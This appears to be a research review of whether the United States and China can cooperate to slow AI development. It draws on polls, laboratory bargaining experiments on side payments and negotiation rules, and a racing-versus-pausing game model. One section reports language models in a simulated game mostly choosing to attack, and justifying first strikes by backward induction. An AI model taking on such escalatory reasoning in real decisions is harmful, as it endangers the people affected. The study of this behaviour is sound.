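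The split almost disappears when a question offers cooperation instead. *民意反差*, by 余 (Yu), describes a September 2026 YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters, in which 85% chose working with China to reduce AI risks over winning the AI race as soon as possible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which promotes such cooperation, co-sponsored the poll, and the question did not mention what the United States might have to give up. Still, the results are consistent if many Americans would accept restraint that also binds China but not restraint by their own country alone. Those would be the preferences of a player in a coordination game. Americans who insist on staying ahead are harder to satisfy, because China cannot accept an American lead as a condition of a deal if its own public and leaders also want to be ahead.

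As far as anyone can tell, the Chinese public is relaxed about AI, while the country's leaders warn about losing control of it. Neither group is pressing for a slowdown.

An agreement has to satisfy governments first, since they negotiate and enforce it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that the rising perceived harm from uncontrolled AI creates more room for cooperation, but that greater public concern does not necessarily change policy. Public opinion probably matters more for whether an agreement lasts than for whether it is signed. A US president can make some international commitments alone, and the next president can often abandon them, so a deal is more likely to last if both Democratic and Republican voters like it. A formal treaty would also need the consent of two thirds of the Senate. In China, voters cannot remove the leadership for signing or breaking a deal.

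An agreement between the United States and China alone could face public opposition in other countries. Poushter and colleagues found that more people trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. If the United States and China agreed on limits and asked everyone else to comply, many governments would have to defend rules written by powers their citizens trust less.

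### Preference or belief

A side payment could persuade an eager government to slow AI development whether it differs from a cautious one in preferences or in beliefs. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the cautious government wants the level of development to fall from 10 to 5. The eager government would lose 12.5 by its own estimate. The cautious one would gain 27.5 if it differs only in how much it values the benefits, and 137.5 if it differs only in how dangerous it thinks AI is. In either case, it could afford to compensate the eager government for its loss. If the two disagree about the danger, evidence could make the payment unnecessary.

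Some states, including many developing countries, mainly want growth and access to AI, so their disagreement seems to be about priorities. Money, or a share in the technology, could plausibly persuade them to support limits. The United States and China seem to face a different obstacle. Both governments acknowledge that AI could be dangerous, but each refuses to slow down mostly because of the other. Payment would do little to change this, because few governments would accept money to give a rival what they regard as a decisive advantage. A reliable way for each to check that the other had also stopped might help more.

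Estimates of the danger still matter, because a government will give up more to avoid a likely disaster than an unlikely one. Finke expects beliefs to converge as the risks become more apparent, and suggests a joint survey of American and Chinese experts as a first step. Leaders can change their language quickly, as Trump did when he went from "sick conspiracy" to "joint guardrails" within about two months, though he did not promise to slow down. Chatham House is less hopeful, arguing that agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk, and that private companies hold much of the information needed for one and have commercial reasons to withhold it.

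## What happened when bilateral and structured deals were tested in a laboratory?

In theory, a cautious party can pay an eager one to hold back, leaving both better off. Ghidoni and colleagues tested whether people manage this in practice, using the geoengineering game described earlier. In that game, free driving pushes the six teams' total production to 10, although a total of 6 would be best for the group.

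The Coase theorem gives economists a general reason to expect such deals to work. It holds that if parties can bargain without cost and know one another's payoffs, they will agree on whatever gives them the most in total, regardless of who has the right to act. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer are usually credited with the first explicit laboratory test, in 1982, and according to *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) their results confirmed the theorem. *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024) describes a model in which a deal is affordable, because the countries that want less cooling gain enough from it to compensate those that want more.

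### Three versions of the game

The experiment took place in Bologna in 2018 with 264 students, who earned €21 each on average. As in the earlier test of free driving, teams of two played ten rounds against one other team and then fifteen in a group of six. The first five rounds had no side payments, so that everyone could learn the basic game. From the sixth round on, each team played one of three versions of the game.

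The first version had 72 students and did not allow side payments. Abatayo and colleagues used the same data to show free driving.

In the second version, called "decentralized", another 72 students could make side payments through pairwise offers. Before each round of production, a team could offer any other team between 1 and 150 tokens to produce less than, more than or exactly some amount from 0 to 15. Everyone saw all the offers before choosing how much to produce.

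The remaining 120 students played the "structured" version, which changed three things:

- **Who could offer.** The teams with the highest ideal point in a group could receive offers but not make them.
- **What they could offer.** A payer chose between two amounts, 34 or 70 tokens, and between two requests, a total of 2 or a total of 6.
- **How blocs worked.** In groups of six, every offer went to both teams with an ideal point of 10. They received the money only if each of them produced exactly half of the requested total, and they split it equally.

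The third change had no effect in groups of two, where only one team could receive an offer. This makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of the menu from the effect of the blocs.

In both versions with payments, offers were binding. If the receiver produced what the payer had asked for, the computer transferred the money. Payers therefore could not break their promises, and receivers could not secretly produce more than they had agreed to. Agreements between governments have to guard against both, so the experiment tested bargaining under unusually favourable conditions.

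### Why one payer was not enough

In a group of two, a deal that benefits both teams is easy to find. Suppose a cautious team has an ideal point of 2 and an eager team has an ideal point of 10. Under free driving the total is 10. If the eager team cuts its production to 2, it loses 80 tokens by missing its ideal point but saves 32 in effort, a net loss of 48. The cautious team gains 80. Any payment between 48 and 80 therefore benefits both, including the menu's 70. When the two ideal points are only 4 apart, the eager team has a net loss of 24 and the cautious team gains 40, so a payment of 34 works.

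A deal is harder to reach with six teams. Suppose the two teams with an ideal point of 10 each produce 5 under free driving and would each have to cut to 3 to reach the best total of 6. Each would save 8 tokens in effort but lose 40 by missing its ideal point, so each needs at least 32 in compensation, or 64 between them. Each of the other four teams gains 40 from the cut. A single payer would have to spend at least 64 to gain 40, but two payers can share the cost and still come out ahead.

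The table shows what each team earns in a round. The last column assumes that two of the four cautious teams pay 34 each, the cheapest option on the structured menu, so each eager team receives 34.

| Ideal point | Free driving, total of 10 | Total of 6, before payments | Total of 6, after paying or receiving 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 110 | 76 |
| 6 | 110 | 150 | 116 |
| 10 | 130 | 98 | 132 |

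Everyone gains from the deal, but not equally. Compared with free driving, a cautious team that pays is 6 tokens better off, while one that doesn't pay is 40 better off, so each of the four cautious teams would rather let two others pay. If only one team offers 34 tokens, however, the eager teams refuse and nobody gains. Any two of the four can fund the deal, which gives six possible pairs and no obvious way to choose among them. Free driving without payments also remains a Nash equilibrium, because no team can gain by making an offer on its own.

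In the decentralized version, the payers must also choose different teams to pay, again without talking to one another. Paying only one of the eager teams achieves nothing, because the other will make up for whatever the paid team cuts.

Other teams can also undo a deal. The two teams with an ideal point of 2 could offer 70 each in return for a total of 2, which would be enough to persuade both eager teams. But a team with an ideal point of 6 would then find the total too low and raise it to 6 itself, so the most cautious teams would have paid for a level they did not get. Payments can therefore move the group to the compromise in the middle, but not below it.

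### What the teams achieved

The table gives averages per round. Each p-value compares one version with the version without payments. It is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the rules had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant. The best results for groups of two are averages over the three kinds of pair.

| | No payments | Decentralized | Structured | Best possible |
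|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six teams:** total produced | 9.84 | 9.50 (p = 0.228) | 8.24 (p = 0.020) | 6 |
| **Six teams:** group payoff | 586 | 605 (p = 0.522) | 633 (p = 0.030) | 716 |
| **Two teams:** total produced | 8.29 | 8.03 (p = 0.506) | 6.33 (p = 0.020) | 3.33 |
| **Two teams:** group payoff | 203 | 198 (p = 0.635) | 216 (p = 0.166) | 233 |

In groups of six, structured offers closed about a third of the gap between the payoff without side payments and the best possible payoff. Decentralized offers closed about a seventh, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Neither type of offer significantly changed the inequality in the teams' earnings.

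Even the structured result was only 13 above the 620 that a group would earn from free driving without mistakes, and the decentralized groups earned less than 620.

The structured average of 8.24 also combines two different outcomes. The most common total was still 10, but 6 was almost as common. In some rounds the group reached the best total, and in others free driving continued as if payments did not exist, so the average does not reflect a small improvement in most rounds.

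These averages come from few groups. Six groups of six people played without payments, six groups played the decentralized version, and ten played the structured one. With so few groups, only a large effect was likely to be statistically significant, so the experiment cannot rule out a small benefit from decentralized offers.

A software fault affected five of the ten structured groups of six. When only one of the two eager teams had met a request, part of the results screen wrongly showed that the payment had gone through, although the computer calculated the earnings correctly. The researchers ran two more sessions after finding the fault and kept all the data. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghidoni and colleagues report an average total of 8.47 in the groups with the fault and 8.01 in those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.675). The fault is therefore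 unlikely to explain the benefit of structure. It also cannot explain the improvement in groups of two, which it did not affect.

The earlier version also separates the three kinds of pair:

| Ideal points of the two teams | Best total | No payments | Decentralized | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 2 | 6.00 | 6.37 | 3.78 |
| 6 and 10 | 6 | 8.97 | 8.30 | 7.36 |
| 2 and 10 | 2 | 9.90 | 9.43 | 7.84 |

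Structure significantly reduced the total in the first two kinds of pair, but not in the third (p = 0.175), where the teams disagreed most. Pairs of the third kind had the most to gain from a deal and ended up furthest from their best total. Reaching that total required the larger payment of 70, but a cautious team could instead pay 34 for half the cut, which gave a total of 6. Each version had only six to ten pairs of each kind, so the difference between kinds is suggestive at best.

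### Why so few deals succeeded

In theory, every round could have ended with a side payment. The next table shows how often one did. The paper's conclusion gives the highest frequency as 64%, but its own table gives 68%.

| Share of rounds in which | Two teams, decentralized | Two teams, structured | Six teams, decentralized | Six teams, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody made an offer | 14% | 32% | 3% | 13% |
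| teams made offers, but no receiver met the terms | 57% | 20% | 29% | 59% |
| at least one payment went through | 29% | 48% | 68% | 28% |

The teams tried to escape free driving, since groups of six nearly always made at least one offer. Decentralized groups of six even completed payments in more than twice the share of rounds that structured groups did. But in 40% of the decentralized rounds only one team paid, which is not enough to buy a worthwhile cut. At least two teams paid in 28% of decentralized rounds and 23% of structured ones. Structure therefore made the teams' money more effective when they shared the cost, but it did not lead them to share it more often.

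One reason is that the decentralized payers often chose the wrong targets. In 36% of the 53 rounds in which the two eager teams received at least two offers between them, all the offers went to the same team, which left the other free to make up the difference. This could not happen in the structured version, where every offer covered both teams. Completing more payments was associated with significantly higher earnings in the structured groups (p = 0.008) but not in the decentralized groups (p = 0.858).

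Many offers were also too low. This is easiest to judge in groups of two, where the value of an offer does not depend on what other teams are offering. Ghidoni and colleagues compared each offer to an eager team with what both sides would earn under free driving:

| Offers to the eager team, groups of two | Decentralized | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| would benefit the payer | 88% | 89% |
| would benefit the receiver | 28% | 79% |
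| would benefit both | 21% | 76% |
| share of mutually beneficial offers that the receiver took | 43% (6 of 14) | 81% (62 of 77) |

Payers in both versions looked after their own interests, but in the decentralized version they usually asked receivers to accept a loss. Receivers were also partly responsible, since they rejected more than half of the 14 decentralized offers that would have benefited both sides. That share is very uncertain because there were so few such offers.

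More practice does not seem to solve the problem. The share of mutually beneficial offers rose slightly over time in the structured version and fell slightly in the decentralized one. In one extra session, teams played the decentralized game in pairs for fifteen more rounds, and free driving persisted.

The researchers looked for other explanations in teammates' messages to each other and in a quiz about the rules. Confusion accounted for only 7% of messages about offers in the decentralized version and 3% in the structured one. Teams in the structured version made slightly more mistakes on the quiz, yet got better results. Teammates rarely mentioned concern for the other teams or resentment of them. The most common specific topic was that offers were useless, which made up about a third of the messages in both versions. The eager teams may also have come to feel entitled to their ideal point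 and wanted more than bare compensation for giving it up, but the experiment could not test this.

The stakes were small. Two tokens were worth one cent, so a successful deal at 34 tokens left each payer in a group of six only three cents better off per round. Someone might reasonably give up three cents to avoid rewarding a team that was causing the problem. Ghidoni and colleagues argue against this explanation because teams were no more likely to make an offer when free driving cost them the most. But the cost varied only between 20 and 40 cents a round, so this is weak evidence of how people would behave if the stakes were high.

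The ban on talking between teams may have mattered more. Two cautious teams that could talk might have agreed to pay 34 each. Ghidoni and colleagues note that most experiments on the Coase theorem allow free conversation and typically find that people reach efficient deals, while two earlier experiments without it had similarly disappointing results. The way people talk may also matter. *Behind the Screens* (Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues, 2023) found that efficient decisions were 22.5 percentage points less common when people bargained through digital media than face to face.

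### The menu or the blocs?

The comparison between groups of two and groups of six suggests that the structured version worked better for some reason other than the teams negotiating as blocs.

Structure helped even with two teams, where there are no blocs of payers or receivers. The average total was 1.71 units lower in the structured version than in the decentralized one (p = 0.005). If blocs had added an important further advantage, the difference should have been larger with six teams, where they came into play. It was smaller, at 1.26 units, though the estimated change of −0.468 is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.535). For both group sizes, the advantage of structure was about a third of the amount by which groups overshot their best total without payments.

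Ghidoni and colleagues therefore attribute most of the improvement to the narrower range of offers. The comparison supports the conclusion that people found good deals more easily when they had fewer options, whether there were two parties or six. It does not show that multilateral deals work better than bilateral ones. The abstract contrasts "unstructured bilateral agreements" with "a structured framework", but teams made both kinds of deal in groups of two and in groups of six.

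Much of the teams' success in making acceptable offers came from the menu, which made low offers difficult. It allowed four combinations of payment and request, or twelve cases across the three kinds of pair. If the payer produces nothing itself, the receiver gains in ten of the twelve. A team choosing at random would therefore have made an acceptable offer 83% of the time, about as often as the real teams did (79%). The payers' own judgement shows mainly in how they avoided overly generous offers. Only four of the twelve cases benefit both sides, but 76% of the actual offers did.

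The result also depends on a well-designed menu. The experimenters knew every team's payoffs and chose amounts that made the best total achievable. If they had offered a choice between 45 and 90 tokens, no deal on the menu would have benefited both sides in any of the three pairs. A bad menu could be worse than open bargaining, in which the parties can search for a sum that benefits both.

Teams also got different help in the two versions. All teams had a calculator for testing production choices, but only structured teams could include side payments in it. According to the translated instructions in the earlier version of the paper, only structured teams saw a worked example of how much an eager team loses by cutting its production. Decentralized teams failed mostly because they offered too little, so the extra help could account for some of the difference that the researchers attribute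 to the menu.

The case against the blocs is not conclusive either. No group of six teams used the short menu while making pairwise deals, and none formed blocs while choosing from the full range of offers, so the comparison has to assume that a short menu helps six teams about as much as it helps two. Blocs could also have had opposite effects that cancelled out. They prevented payers from choosing the wrong target, but made every payment depend on both eager teams producing exactly the right amount, which may be one reason so few payments went through. With only ten groups on one side of the comparison and six on the other, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that blocs have no effect.

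### From the laboratory to AI

Other researchers have found free driving in this kind of game, so the problem that side payments were meant to solve is not limited to the students in Bologna. In *Solar Geoengineering, Free‑Driving and Conflict* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2024), 192 students at the University of Wyoming played as individuals in groups of three, with new partners each round. The totals again came close to the free-driving prediction, although the most eager players usually produced less than predicted and the others usually produced some. There is less evidence on side payments. Heyen and Tavoni describe no other experiment that tests them for geoengineering.

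Negotiations between governments differ from the experiment in ways that could make a deal easier or harder. Diplomats can talk for years, form blocs of their own choosing and employ experts to work out what the other side would accept. But the students knew exactly how much everyone wanted, while governments can hide or misstate their preferences. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Private Information*, found that two-person bargaining was significantly less efficient when information was private, and that it often broke down. *Applications of the Coase Theorem*, however, mentions an experiment in which keeping payoffs private made no difference. Still, an eager government has an obvious reason to exaggerate how much it would lose by accepting restraint.

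The clearest lesson for AI, again an inference, is that if two countries can both develop frontier AI, paying one to slow down may achieve little while the other continues. An offer that depends on both holding back avoids that waste, but it also lets either country block the deal.

The result on menus suggests that governments might do better to negotiate over a few complete packages, each combining a specific limit with specific compensation, than to leave every term open. But whoever wrote those packages would know less about what each party wants than the experimenters did. Each government would also push for packages that favoured it, so some of the bargaining that the menu removed in the laboratory would return as a dispute over what to put on the menu.

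## Do other experiments on negotiation rules point the same way?

Mostly they do. A short menu of offers worked better than open bargaining in Bologna, and experiments with different games also find that people cooperate more when they negotiate over one simple term. But the rules that helped depended on conditions that AI diplomacy may not meet, such as players who all want more cooperation, or a known point at which disaster strikes. Most of these experiments study free riding rather than free driving, so they apply to AI only if restraint counts as the contribution.

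### One number for everyone

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, put 500 people in Munich into groups of four. In the main version the players had unequal endowments, and each unit that anyone invested paid every player between 0.4 and 0.8. Investing therefore lost money for the investor, although the group earned most when its members invested 300 units between them. Players first decided whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined exchanged proposals for three minutes under one of three rules:

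- **Individual:** each player committed only itself, as countries do under the Paris Agreement on climate change.
- **Tailored:** the players had to agree unanimously on a list with a separate amount for each of them.
- **Uniform:** each player proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal bound all who had joined.

The table shows how much the groups invested, as a percentage of the best total.

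| | Individual | Tailored | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal players, commitments enforced | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Unequal players, commitments not enforced | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Identical players, commitments enforced | 41% | 58% | 57% |

The uniform rule works because a player who raises the lowest proposal raises everyone's commitment along with its own. If each of three members contributes one more unit, a player who gets back 0.4 per unit pays 1 and receives 1.2. Under the tailored rule, each player wants a list in which the others commit to more. Only 43% of those negotiations produced a deal, although the deals were ambitious, averaging 87% of the best level.

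When all four players were identical, the tailored and uniform rules did equally well. Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that unequal players had struggled with tailored deals because no division of the burden stood out as the obvious one. That can explain why the tailored rule improved from 48% to 58%, but most of the gap closed because the uniform rule fell from 83% to 57%, which their conclusion does not explain.

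These results support the finding from Bologna that fewer options make good deals easier to reach. They also show that a simple rule needs enforcement to work well. Enforcement added 31 percentage points under the uniform rule, but only 11 under the individual rule and 14 under the tailored rule.

The uniform rule would be risky for AI, however. If each government proposed a limit on development and the loosest proposal bound everyone, a single government that wanted no limit would get its way, which is free driving again. The rule worked in Munich because all four players wanted the group to invest at least 300. Schmidt and Ockenfels recognise that some countries will always oppose an ambitious climate policy, and suggest starting with a club of major players and using penalties and payments to draw in the rest later. That is harder in AI, because the major players are among the countries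 most eager to develop it.

Governments would also have to choose the rule, whereas the experimenters in Munich imposed it. In *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory*, Zhong, Jacoby and colleagues (2025) had about 300 people play two small games and then pick one to play again. People cooperated 94% of the time in a game with a single stable outcome and 49% of the time in a basic game, but only 43% of those who compared the two preferred the more cooperative one. This is weak evidence, because they were choosing a game for themselves rather than a treaty for a country, but it suggests that people don't automatically pick the rules that make them cooperate.

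### Who joins

A rule helps only if enough parties accept it. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let groups of four set up an organisation that punished any member who did not contribute everything they had. Players first said whether they were willing to join. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and the organisation formed only if they all agreed to go ahead. It could not punish anyone who stayed out.

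An example shows why a player might stay out. Suppose each player has one unit of money, each unit contributed pays 0.4 to all four players, and the organisation costs nothing to run. If three players join, each earns 1.2 instead of the 1 it would have without an organisation. The outsider keeps its unit and earns 2.2, but would earn only 1.6 by joining, so standard theory predicts an organisation of three.

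The players behaved differently. By the final rounds, 70–100% of groups had formed an organisation, and on average about three quarters of the organisations included everyone. Players were very reluctant to form an organisation that left anyone out, even when its members would have gained. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfairness. Refusing a partial deal can press the outsider to join, but it can also leave everyone without a deal. An AI agreement that left out a capable state might face the same resistance within its member states, even if it would make them safer.

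Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, are less optimistic about voluntary coalitions. Few players joined when membership required them to do whatever was best for the members as a whole. Contrary to the theory, asking less of members did not lead more players to join. Letting each member suggest a minimum contribution and making the lowest suggestion binding, as in Munich, did help. Groups often came close to the best result when everyone had to take part in setting the minimum. When membership was voluntary, the gap between insiders and outsiders made members less willing to contribute.

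The voting rule inside a coalition may matter less. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared unanimity, a qualified majority and a simple majority, and found no significant difference in the players' overall welfare.

### A deal among the largest parties first

The United States and China could agree on limits first and then negotiate with everyone else. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) tested a similar sequence in groups of six. Two rich players had £30 each, and four poor players had £10 each. The money stood for emissions, and each player said how much of their own money they demanded to keep. If the demands totaled no more than 60% of the group's £100, all players kept what they had demanded. This limit fell every two rounds, down to 30%. A group that exceeded the limit in all eight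 rounds kept only a tenth of its money.

In some versions, the rich players, the poor players or both began by negotiating a binding cap on their own demands. The table shows how many groups reached a global agreement.

| Who made a prior deal | Agreed before the target tightened | Agreed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64% | 86% |
| The two rich players | 50% | 100% |
| The four poor players | 80% | 90% |
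| Both sets of players, separately | 55% | 100% |

With only ten to fourteen groups in each version, these differences are inconclusive. The terms of the rich players' deals were more closely related to success. In groups that agreed before the target tightened, the rich had capped their demands at 62% of their money on average, compared with 73% in the other groups. The poor players' caps were not significantly related to success. The correlation may not mean that the rich players' deals caused success, since generous rich players might have helped their groups without a prior deal.

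Restraint by the rich players could also backfire. When a group failed to agree, the poor players raised their demands in the next round by almost four percentage points for each rich player that had met the target. Smaller AI powers might likewise respond to an American and Chinese slowdown by going faster, although they could do so only if they had the chips and expertise.

### When players know where disaster strikes

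According to Barrett's theory, described earlier, a known threshold for disaster gives states a reason to keep a treaty, and uncertainty about the threshold removes that reason. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and announced non-binding pledges.

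If the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth is better off buying 15 too, because this completes the total and avoids a €15 loss at a net cost of €5.25. If the others buy nothing, the tenth player's chips cannot prevent the loss. The players therefore have a coordination problem, and each needs only to be confident that the others will buy their chips.

If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, a €1 chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

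The results fit this closely. Groups avoided the loss in 18 of the 20 games with a known threshold, including all ten in which they did not know whether they stood to lose €10 or €20. When the threshold was uncertain, the loss was certain in 16 of 20 games and at least 80% likely in the rest.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation fails. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 payment, so buying it is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by at least €0.95. With a loss of €15, the uncertainty range can be no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The first and last rows of the table appear to reuse groups from the 2012 paper.

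| Possible thresholds | Reduction in a player's expected loss from one more chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Uncertainty about the point at which AI becomes dangerous is surely much greater than the few per cent that ended cooperation here. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did particularly badly when they did not know the odds of each possible threshold, which is close to the situation with AI.

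However, a larger loss makes cooperation worthwhile over a wider range of possible thresholds. By the same formula, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would have made cooperation worthwhile even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Governments that expected an AI catastrophe to be far worse than what they would lose through restraint could therefore have reason to cooperate despite great uncertainty, but a government that doubts there is any catastrophe to avoid would not.

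A treaty could set a precise limit on training computation, but going slightly over it would not cause a catastrophe. The limit would therefore deter states only if others responded when one crossed it.

Better evidence about the threshold might help if it arrived in time. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Most groups initially knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, which did not significantly increase their contributions. Others learned that it was between $108 and $132 and contributed significantly more than groups that received no warning.

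At a threshold of $120, the average of all these ranges, 70% of groups with the precise warning would have avoided disaster, compared with 30% of groups with no warning and 90% of groups that knew the threshold from the start. But only two of the ten groups with the precise warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, even though that was just $22 per player. Tests of AI systems for dangerous capabilities could serve as a similar warning, but they would have to locate the danger quite precisely.

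### Pledges and public grades

Governments often make voluntary pledges and let others review them, as in the Paris Agreement. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) studied this approach with 195 students in groups of five. The game again involved cheap and expensive chips and an uncertain threshold. In three of the four versions, players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, halfway through the contributions or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

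Reviews mainly changed what players said they would do. Pledges were higher in all three versions with reviews, but contributions rose noticeably only when players expected grades at the end. In that version, contributions were 19% higher than without reviews and the average chance of disaster was 62% instead of 84%. The increase in contributions could still be due to chance (p = 0.112).

Halfway through the game, players' grades depended on what they had contributed, not on what they had pledged. At the end, graders gave worse grades to players who had pledged more, because many of these players had contributed less than they promised.

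This review was also easier than a review of AI pledges would be, because the players could see exactly what everyone had contributed. A government reviewing another country's AI pledges would first need a way to find out what that country's developers were doing.

### Could talking replace structure?

Most Coase theorem experiments with free conversation succeeded, which suggests that talking might have helped the Bologna teams in some of the ways the menu did. The teams' main problems were deciding who should pay and guessing what the other side would accept, and people can solve both by talking.

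Exchanging offers is not enough, though. Ghidoni and colleagues point out that the screen listing every offer was a form of structured communication, and the open version still failed. The players in Munich had three minutes to revise their proposals and could see what each would earn them, but most tailored negotiations failed. Only 12.5% of players strongly agreed afterwards that they had needed more time.

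Free conversation lets people explain their proposals and reassure one another, which seems to help even when some have a reason to cheat. According to *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups facing a shared risk did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The cooperative players kept cooperating longer when the group fell behind, but talk had no effect on the true free riders. Pledges had a similar limit in Magdeburg, where players kept them when it was in their interest and mostly broke them otherwise.

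If the Bologna teams mainly lacked communication, a menu would help diplomats, who can already talk to each other, less than it helped the teams. Talking still could not replace the computer's enforcement of every deal in the experiment.

### Language models as players

Some researchers now run such games with AI systems as the players. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used four large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each round, every player either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. The models received only a ranking of the outcomes, which was that of a prisoner's dilemma. Each version of the experiment consisted of 80 games.

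| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two players, told there were ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who could send public messages | 42.5% |

These results are better evidence about the models than about states. Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of game theory, and in the ten-round version they often justified their attacks with the textbook argument that cooperation unravels backwards from a known last round. Chupilkin does not claim that governments would behave the same way. The models also differed greatly in how readily they attacked, so the averages depend on which models took part.

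Much of the increase with three players could be simple arithmetic, so it may not favour bilateral agreements. If two players attack independently and 65% of their games end in an attack, each player attacks about 41% of the time. Three such players would produce an attack in 79% of games without being any more aggressive. That calculation probably overstates the effect, because two copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. The models' written reasoning shifted towards striking first when there were three of them, so the extra player may also have changed how they approached the game. None of the players could sign a binding agreement, so the experiment does not show whether two parties could negotiate one more easily than three.

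## What changes when the players are racing for an advantage?

The teams in Bologna wanted different amounts of a shared activity, but none of them could win anything by outproducing the others. Every round started afresh, so overproducing brought no lead in the next one, and a bad round usually cost a team less than a euro. In an AI race, by contrast, the first developer of a very powerful system might gain a lasting economic or military advantage, its lead might grow, and an accident along the way could ruin everyone permanently. Models that include these features show how the features affect both the temptation to go ahead and the reasons to stop.

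### Two states and one prize

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, models two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A pause does not end the contest in this model. It removes the danger, and one of the two states still wins eventually. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe with an assumed probability of 15%. Four other quantities determine what each state should do:

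- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the distance between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W.
- **The cost of loss of control (C)** falls on both states. Each gets −C in a catastrophe, whoever caused it.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, a higher σ means that a lead, or a decision to race, does less to settle who wins.

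If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e<sup>0.15/σ</sup>.

Suppose the two states are level, the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. Each state then wins half the time if both race or both pause, but a state that races alone wins 82% of the time. The table shows the payoffs for two values of C, with State A's payoff listed first.

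| What the states do | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.45, −0.06 |
| Both race | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.13, 0.13 |

When a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Once it is more than about 1.6 times as bad (C = 1.6), they are in a coordination game. Above a C of about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced.

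### When an agreement is needed, unnecessary or hopeless

Roussel and colleagues identify four situations, which they call strategic worlds.

| Situation | What the states do without an agreement | What an agreement could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race. | A promise is hopeless, because at least one state would gain by breaking it. |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race. | An agreement is needed, and may be enough if each state believes the other will keep it. |
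| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. | A promise is hopeless unless the laggard also gets a reward for pausing or a penalty for racing. |
| Safe harmony | Both pause. | An agreement is unnecessary. |

The capability gap affects which of these situations arises. The next table applies the paper's formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Capability gap | Frontrunner's chance if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
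|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

An agreement helps most when the states are evenly matched. A frontrunner with a large lead has room to pause alone, but it then faces the risk that a laggard will see the pause as a chance to overtake.

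Money could help in that case. With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2, the laggard gets 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, but if it pauses, the frontrunner's payoff rises from 0.51 to 0.88. If the frontrunner could give the laggard something worth 0.1 to each of them in return for pausing, both would gain. This is the same kind of bargain as in Bologna, except that the laggard would be selling its chance to win.

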